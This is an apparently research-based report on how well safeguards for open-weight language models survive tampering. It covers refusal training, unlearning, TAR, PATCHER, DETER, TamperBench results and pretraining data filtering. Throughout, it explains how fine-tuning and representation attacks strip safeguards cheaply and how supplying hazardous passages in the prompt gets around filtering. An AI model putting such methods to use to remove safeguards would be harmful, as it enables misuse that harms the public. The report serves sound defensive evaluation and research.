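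The evaluation problems may be the most urgent, because developers are already deciding whether to release models. Safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another, and testing every combination would cost too much, even for a single model. Researchers also measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as training steps, tokens or computing power, which makes their results hard to compare. Platforms such as Hugging Face host huge numbers of models and struggle to find even those that break the platforms' own content rules.

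Casper and colleagues don't rank the 16 problems. In August 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute considered the wider set of measures for open-weight models. Their best guess was that two of the most important were filtering training data and full-access audits, in which auditors can examine and modify the weights. Such an audit doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it gives a developer a reason to hold a model back while that is still possible.

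It is unclear who will do this research. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. They also expect limited rewards for individual researchers, since enough effort will defeat any safeguard they invent. Some major open-weight developers add to the problem by not consistently promising to refrain from legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith.

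### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues also checked which safeguards developers describe in their own documentation. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released general-purpose models that year. They searched the technical reports and model cards of each organisation's most downloaded model family for the five groups of safeguards on their list.

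The documentation for six of the ten models mentioned selecting training data for safety. The discussion ran to one to three sentences for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, a paragraph for OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4, and a whole section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some of these passages concern later stages of training, not the initial stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in a separate paper on gpt-oss. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance. The documentation for the other four models, DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned none of these five measures.

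Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have done work they don't mention. A company may, for example, test a model for tampering and keep the results to itself. They also left out filters that companies publish alongside their models, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have done, and did not judge whether the reported measures worked. They suggest that developers may not be using these safeguards, may be using them without saying so, or may lack effective methods. Each case calls for a different response. Disclosure rules would reveal unreported work, for example, but wouldn't supply effective methods if developers lack them.

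No one seems to have repeated this audit for the models of 2026. Other evidence suggests that some developers have changed how they release models but have improved their documentation less. The clearest example of change is Z.ai, which in August 2026 delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights so that it could test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner is not entirely neutral, because Concordia later published its risk framework with Z.ai. That framework treats tampering tests as necessary before an open-weight release but contains no results from such tests on Z.ai's own models.

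Moonshot also offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service eleven days before publishing its weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came with weights on the day they were announced, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI assessed the model's hacking abilities before the weights were due (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But NVIDIA, which lists the model on its own platform, notes that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the training datasets or how the company collected them.

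American developers don't necessarily document more. Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, with almost nothing of interest in the training-data documentation. Later that month the company published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which commits it to robust safety testing, staged releases and research on separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

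A broader survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Many safety sections warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. The amount of documentation depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to a model's popularity, so market demand alone probably won't improve it.

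Tampering tests are the most important omission, since they show what someone determined to misuse a model could make it do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that major developers have begun to adopt safeguards designed for open weights. Its example, gpt-oss, is the only model in the 2025 audit with reported tampering tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, still calls it uncommon to assess what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

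## Safeguards meant to survive modification of the weights

Before anyone can test how well a model resists tampering, they have to decide what would count as breaking it. Since enough fine-tuning can probably undo any safeguard, the useful question is how much that would cost. The tamper resistance of a model is the least cost of any modification, within a stated class, that lifts its harmful performance above a threshold while leaving it useful. In symbols:

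$$R(\theta) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \{\, c(a) \;:\; h(a(\theta)) \ge \tau, \;\; u(a(\theta)) \ge u(\theta) - \delta \,\}$$

θ stands for the released weights, 𝒜 for the class of modifications, and c(a) for the cost of a modification a. The function h measures harmful performance and u measures usefulness. The threshold τ is the level of harmful performance that matters, and δ is how much usefulness the attacker will give up. If no modification in the class succeeds, R is infinite. A safeguard withstands a budget B if R is greater than B. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition that counts cost in training steps, each of which is a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples.

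Some kinds of tampering need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. A model tested only against fine-tuning may therefore be far easier to misuse than its published figure suggests.

A claim of tamper resistance covers only attackers within an assumed budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. It excludes attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the model's training cost, because they could train a model without safeguards themselves.

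Tests of dangerous knowledge often use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful when the model scores above 60%. A lower threshold would make every defence look weaker. The questions are only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a model that scores above 60% can't necessarily help anyone build a weapon.

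Without the condition on usefulness, a developer could achieve perfect resistance by replacing the weights with random noise, and an attacker would count as successful for producing a model that complies with every request but gives useless answers. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) came close to the second case in *TAMPERBENCH* when they pushed one model as far as they could towards harmful answers. Its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%.

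R is also a minimum over every modification in the class, and nobody can try them all. A successful attack proves that R is no higher than the resources that attack used, but a failed attack proves much less, because another attack may succeed with the same resources or fewer. Estimates of tamper resistance therefore tend to fall as more people test them.

### Refusal training and unlearning

To train refusals, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals and fine-tunes the model until refusing becomes the likely response. Many developers also train the model to prefer the safer of two answers. Both methods change how the model tends to respond, but the knowledge it would need to comply with a harmful request stays in the weights. Reversing the change takes very little data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites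 an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough.

Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. The developer prepares a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of harmless text, then trains the model to do badly on the first and as well as before on the second. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. RMU pushes the representations of hazardous text towards a random vector and keeps those of other text close to their original values.

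Unlearning works well when models are tested with ordinary questions. Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. Fine-tuning attacks then raised the score to an average of 64.9%. One popular explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it, so a little training recovers it.

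### Training against simulated attacks

If fine-tuning is the threat, a developer can try including it in the training. The best-known method of this kind is Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which need not resist tampering. A second stage then repeats the following cycle, 750 times in the main experiments:

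1. Simulated attackers take copies of the current weights and fine-tune them on hazardous data for 64 steps.
2. The developer's software measures how much of the unwanted ability each attacked copy has recovered.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less.
4. In the same adjustment, it pulls the model back towards its normal behaviour on harmless text.

The objective behind this cycle is:

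$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}} \left[ L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta); D_{\mathrm{TR}}) \right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}} \, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta; D_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

The objective has two levels because attack(θ), the weights an attacker reaches by starting from θ and training towards their own goal, is itself the result of an optimisation. 𝔼 is the average over the simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, applies to the weights after the attack, and is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text (D_TR). The retain loss, L_retain, applies to the weights before any attack. It combines the model's error in predicting harmless text (D_retain) with a penalty for internal representations that drift from their values at the start of the second stage. The two λs set the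 balance between these losses, and in the experiments on weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance three or four times the weight of retention.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the outcome of 64 further steps takes a great deal of computation. As an approximation, TAR finds the direction that would make the attacked copy worse at the hazardous task and moves the original weights in that direction.

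The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, made a big difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, it disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered. The disruption lasted through the whole simulated attack when they instead maximised entropy, which means making the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible tokens.

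Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On the biology questions, the protected model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after, about half of what the RMU model recovered. The results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar. However, general knowledge scores fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that protection varied against some attacks unlike those in training, including methods that adjust only a small set of weights. They expected later work could easily fix this.

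### How the claims fared in outside tests

The original papers on these safeguards reported some of their weaknesses. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence that makes a model's representations of harmful text look random. Its appendix describes a stronger attack that defeated the method, and reports that the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the random choices made in training. The defence survived three passes through the attack data with one seed, but a single pass at the same setting defeated it with another.

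Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then re-examined both RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), routine variations overturned the original conclusions. These included repeating the attack with other random seeds, using different training software and changing the format of the prompts. Qi and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on the methods of the time, but did not rule out durable safeguards. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) also found that defences designed to resist tampering could be easy to undo.

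According to Casper and colleagues, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but the best defence in outside tests has lasted several hundred steps. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning have usually failed within dozens of steps. Because one step normally uses several examples, the gap between the reported resistance and the outside results may be narrower than it looks. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps.

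Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compare defences more directly, putting many through the same test on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They varied one routine training setting and recorded how many steps the attack took to pass 60% on the biology questions. At the attacker's best setting, the attack took 10 steps on an undefended model. RMU raised this to 23, RepNoise to 30 and TAR to 66, the most of any method applied after pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge). At the least effective setting, the attack on TAR had still not passed 60% after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only that setting would have overestimated TAR's resistance almost eightfold.

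A defence can also pass a fair test and fail soon afterwards. *A Few Steps Further* tested six defences and argues that they erode if the attacker keeps training. It borrows a rule from older research on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems, which is that evaluators should double the attacker's effort and check that the success rate stays the same. Few realistic attackers could run 100 training steps but not 1,000.

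### TamperBench

Much of this confusion arose because researchers tested their own defences with their own methods. Hossain and colleagues, whose study of 21 models was mentioned earlier, built TamperBench to test models and defences against the same attacks. Sixteen of the 21 were ordinary models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by the people who invented them.

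The suite covers nine kinds of tampering. Two involve fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate a business that damages safeguards by accident. Six use harmful data, and one disturbs the model's internal representations without changing the weights. For each combination of model and attack, software tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. The measure of harm, StrongREJECT, scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is.

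For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 to 0.90. The attacks that used harmless data also raised harmfulness, but by less. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

TAR did best of the five defended models. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, but it had lost most of its usefulness before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro compared with the original's 0.45. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart, preserved general ability but did almost nothing against malicious attacks.

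Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models scoring 0.07 to 0.09 on MMLU-Pro and still easy to misuse. These tests used the inventors' default settings, which may not suit every model, so the team tuned two of the defences and retested them. Tuning sometimes helped a lot against a weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One of the two defences, Booster, cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model against a full-strength attack.

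TamperBench has so far tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, so its results don't show how well a model without dangerous knowledge would resist tampering.

### Defences published since mid-2026

One way to improve on TAR is to simulate longer attacks, but this takes a lot of computation because TAR runs new attacks for every adjustment of the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER in June 2026, a method that avoids most of that computation. PATCHER runs one long simulated attack, records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector", and reuses that vector for many defensive steps. In each step, it trains the model to answer safely both with and without the vector added to its weights.

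The results depended strongly on the attacker's training data. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on one harmful dataset, harmful requests succeeded 18.2% of the time with PATCHER, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 91.2% for TAR. With a different dataset, the rates were 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Another potential weakness is that the theoretical bound on PATCHER's error grows with the gap between the length of the simulated attack and that of the real one, which the attacker chooses.

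In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi started much earlier, asking whether suppressing unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining would make a model harder to corrupt. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. First they removed the documents with the most medical content from the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

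An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a billion-parameter model protected by DETER up to the level of one trained on all the data. The attack took only 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone, and 0.15 million against filtering followed by RMU. DETER therefore took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and it did little damage to general ability. On the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as much, which suggests that the method may improve with scale.

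That trend looks less encouraging when the attack is compared with pretraining. The 2.09 million tokens amount to 0.010% of the billion-parameter model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the share for the three smaller models was between 0.010% and 0.017%. The attack needed more tokens as models grew, but so did pretraining, and the attack's share did not rise. The comparison is imperfect because the largest model had a gentler version of the treatment. No one yet knows whether the results for medicine would carry over to weapons knowledge or to much larger models.

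Another strategy is to deceive people who try to remove safeguards, as *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes. Researchers have also trained false beliefs about hazardous procedures into models, but Casper and colleagues report that such edits often fail to generalise and can disturb the model's beliefs about other subjects.

### Two theoretical limits

Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University, who led the work on RepNoise, has since led two papers on why such defences fail. The first, from February 2026, is about defences that slow down fine-tuning. Its example is SpecDef, a method that rewrites some of a model's weights so that the model gives the same answers but collapses under ordinary fine-tuning. At sufficient strength, SpecDef stopped every standard attack the team tried, and applying it to a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds.

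Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this protection. The attacker has to enlarge the model, but the extra computing power needed grows only with the logarithm of the defender's strength setting, so it doubles when the defender squares that setting. The proof covers a broad class of methods that slow training in this way, and they conclude that future defences will have to work by other means.

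Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in October that removing knowledge from a model can't by itself guarantee resistance to further training. Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, a, which multiplies an input, x, that is always either 1 or −1. The harmful task is to repeat the input. If the developer sets a to 0, the output is always 0 and carries no information about the right answer. Yet one step of training can change a to 1, and the model then performs the task perfectly, because the input contains all the information it needs.

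This example disproves any general rule that a model without the relevant information must be slow to learn it, although real language models are more complicated and few would recover in one step. The speed of learning also depends on how the remaining weights respond to training, which can differ between models that behave identically. In one run with a very small language model, an attacker needed 280 steps to reverse unlearning. When the researchers rewrote the same model in a mathematically equivalent form, with the same outputs, the attacker needed 25. They report a similar effect in a larger model trained on filtered data.

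Neither paper proves that tamper resistance is impossible. A guarantee would need to limit how much progress an attacker can make throughout the attack, and existing guarantees hold only under particular assumptions about what the attacker does. Testers should measure a model in whichever equivalent form is quickest to retrain, because an attacker can choose that form.

### What a higher price would buy

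Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If removing a safeguard takes ten minutes and $30, a stronger defence would add the amounts shown in the table, assuming the attacker used the same hardware throughout. The last row uses the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

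| Rise in cost | Price | Time | Whom it would probably stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | 10 minutes | People without the skill |
| Tenfold | $300 | Under 2 hours | Some of the merely curious |
| Thousandfold | $30,000 | About a week | Most individuals, but not companies, well-funded criminals or states |
| 140,000-fold | $4.2 million | Nearly 3 years | Anyone who could not train a similar model from scratch |

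These prices are illustrative, and the starting price would be higher for the trillion-parameter models of 2026. In Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' comparison, TAR multiplied the number of steps by less than seven. Even a thousandfold increase in the cost of removal would leave it under 1% of the cost of training the model.

The costs in the table also apply only to attackers who remove the safeguards themselves, and many can simply download a model that somebody else has altered. The 3,500 altered models mentioned earlier had about 3,700 downloads each, by the toolmaker's count. Spread over that many downloads, a $30,000 removal would cost roughly $8 per download. A defence therefore has to deter the publisher most willing to pay, and the average user's budget hardly matters. A thousandfold rise in cost might still shrink the supply of altered models considerably, because many hobbyists will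 spend $30 and an evening on a model they mean to give away, but few would spend $30,000. It would do little to stop a state or criminal group that wants a model for its own use.

Safeguards may work better if removing them requires expertise and data rather than just more computing power. An attacker can rent computing power, and its price tends to fall, but expertise and data are harder to buy. An attacker needs only a few easily written examples to remove refusals, but restoring missing knowledge of a specialised field requires good texts on it, which the attacker may not be able to recognise. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding such data would be a real obstacle. If it is, defences that remove knowledge could be much more effective than the number of training steps needed to undo them suggests.

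Supporters of these methods sometimes argue that delay is valuable even if every safeguard eventually fails, because it gives society time to prepare. On the figures above, the delay is a week, which is too short for that and small next to the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability in July 2026. The argument is stronger if the obstacle is skill or data, which could hold some groups back for months or discourage them altogether.

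There is also a good case for modest defences against accidental misuse. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish security, which concerns motivated attackers, from safety, which includes preventing accidental misuse. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to get around the safeguards, so a defence can help it without surviving the worst case. But the defence has to leave the model useful, or the company will choose a different one. TAR currently doesn't do this. CRL comes closer. In TamperBench, it kept the model's general ability, and average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

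## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers apply refusal training and unlearning after a model has learned dangerous information. They can instead remove the relevant text from the training data before training begins, so that the model never learns it.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, unlike refusal training or unlearning, leaves no knowledge for an attacker to recover by retraining the model. A model trained to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous may still contain the answers. A model that has gone through unlearning answers them poorly, but a little further training can restore the knowledge. If a model was never trained on the relevant papers, the attacker has to teach it the subject, which means finding good texts and probably training on them for longer.

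A model that has forgotten dangerous knowledge and one that never learned it may look identical when tested, since both get the questions wrong. A model that lacks the knowledge isn't necessarily hard to teach, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed with a single-weight model. Experiments would have to show whether real language models are slow to learn a missing subject.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

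O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They tried to keep out the biology covered by WMDP, which is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their full filter works in three steps:

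1. A language model reads 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which in the main dataset was about 92% of documents.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter drops those that score above a threshold.

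The keyword search takes little computing, and it means the classifier doesn't have to check most of the text. The team estimates that the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. Filtering the whole dataset took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

Not all of the filtered models used the classifier. The strictest version dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Another used the classifier only in a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific and instructional text.

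The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the longest attack the team tried. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training could withstand.

A further test gives the clearest evidence that suppressing knowledge in a trained model is different from keeping it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous text, quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models gained none. The articles are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models this knowledge,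 so it was presumably still in their weights.

The computing needed for the longest attack is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think that data may be the real obstacle, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a good collection of texts. For comparison, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's collection would need to be.

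The results also call for caution because the team ran the tests itself, and earlier defences often did worse when outsiders tested them. The models were weak by current standards, too, and had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused the filters for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o, and also roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the cuts, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general benchmarks but didn't have the same cuts. OpenAI trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it wasn't. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability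 would predict.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI halved these datasets, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove everything relevant. The same fact often appears in many documents, so it may still appear several times in the half that remains. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that supports this explanation. They tried to keep specialist subjects such as virology and nuclear physics out of models with 800 million parameters, but labelled only half of the training data, so the filter missed any restricted text in the other half. The filtered model learned to predict the restricted text about as well as an unfiltered model that had done 85% of its training. The models were too small to settle what happened in gpt-oss, but the result suggests that removing half of the material on a subject has much less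 than half the effect of removing all of it.

The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues mostly asked factual questions, while OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where a model may be able to make up for missing facts by reasoning.

The filtering may also have worked better than it seemed to, because o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect. Casper and colleagues call the filtering ineffective and conclude that the method may be sensitive to details of how a developer carries it out. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often don't state how much data the developer removed. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing biology data made so little difference, attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

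Anthropic's published results are more positive, but modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the filter. Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, which they describe as a one-third reduction relative to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

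However, the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and part of its score may not have reflected knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost ability.

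They also found that a classifier can do well in trials but badly in use. A filter based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six at sorting artificial examples, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When the team used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. The team suspects that the artificial examples were too unlike real training documents.

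### Whether filtering works better on larger models

Most of the controlled experiments of 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but they compared several sizes, which gives some idea of what would happen at larger scale. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also used medicine as a stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing whole documents and removing individual tokens. With token removal, a gardening article could lose one sentence about infections and keep the rest.

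They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this was about a thirtieth of the full amount with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth with token filtering. Both methods had a bigger effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They speculate that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can get from any text, whereas larger models also learn specialised facts, which a filter can withhold.

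It is less clear that filtering also becomes harder to undo. Compared with recovering from unlearning, Rathi and Radford's largest model needed 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text to recover from document filtering and 13 times as many to recover from token filtering. Undoing document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model took about one three-thousandth as many tokens as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

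These figures measure different things. The medical experiments stop when the model predicts medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does, which it might achieve largely by learning the articles' vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether the model can answer questions. Its unfiltered model had also trained on far more text, so a filtered model had more to catch up on. Still, the gap is large enough that it would be risky to treat 305 million tokens as a general figure for what filtering can withstand.

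Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict the properties of proteins. Such models are usually open-weight, and some developers already filter viruses out of their training data. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses and did little harm on other tasks. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of that data is public, so obtaining it was not an obstacle. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

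### When the missing text comes from somewhere else

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did badly without the passage but well with it. Anyone who can put the right document into the prompt, or connect the model to a search engine, can therefore get around much of the protection without changing the weights.

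Circuit breaking helped against attackers who put a hazardous passage in the prompt, because it disrupts the model's use of such text whatever its source. Models that combined it with data filtering often failed to answer questions even when the passage contained the answer. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a capable agent that can find fifty papers, work out which ones matter and explain them to a beginner. Filtering probably protects best where the information is hard to find, or where using it takes a deeper familiarity with the subject than a few documents can supply.

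For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A company could train a model without the dangerous material and give trusted researchers access to a database that contains it.

### Skills that attackers and defenders share

Filtering is easier when a subject has a clear boundary. Detailed work on enhancing viruses appears in a fairly small set of papers, and most users never need it. Knowledge of cyberattacks is much harder to filter out, because defenders need it too and a model can learn a lot about software flaws just from reading code.

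Moonshot reduced the cyberattack material in the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model than any in the academic experiments, but this lowered the model's score on exploiting real software flaws by only about a tenth. Roland and colleagues had more success withholding cybersecurity papers from small models, but they measured how well the models predicted such papers and did not test whether the models could break into computer systems. They acknowledge that harmful and useful abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap heavily.

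Filtering also doesn't work well against general bad behaviour, because a model doesn't need precise facts to insult people or comply with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

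### Knowledge from harmless text

A model may also work out something that the filter removed. Casper and colleagues note that language models can be surprisingly good at combining scattered pieces of information, and they treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that passed the filter.

The protein experiments offer some evidence that related data helps a filtered model but doesn't replace what was removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed only 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered model stayed behind. When they withheld only some virus families, the models mostly remained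 bad at those families, even though they had seen others.

Filters may miss some dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. Token filtering partly addresses this problem because it can remove a dangerous sentence from an otherwise harmless page.

### What filtering removes by mistake

A filter strict enough to catch nearly everything will also discard a lot of harmless text. In the final phase of the *Deep Ignorance* training, the keyword search alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it passed almost half of the flagged documents. Standard tests showed no damage, but they may miss losses in specialised areas, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data could have unpredictable effects. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary chemistry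 and biology suffered most when they made their filter too aggressive.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering did less damage to a model's ability in biology than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical ability. It also made the models easier to control, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to be bad at recognising questions it should refuse. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused health questions and other questions at similar rates.

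Mistakes in filtering take a lot of compute to correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the compute required as the main limitation of keeping dangerous abilities out of a model during pretraining. Filtering the data can take little compute, as *Deep Ignorance* showed. But a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that it removed too little or too much data, and may then have to repeat the run.

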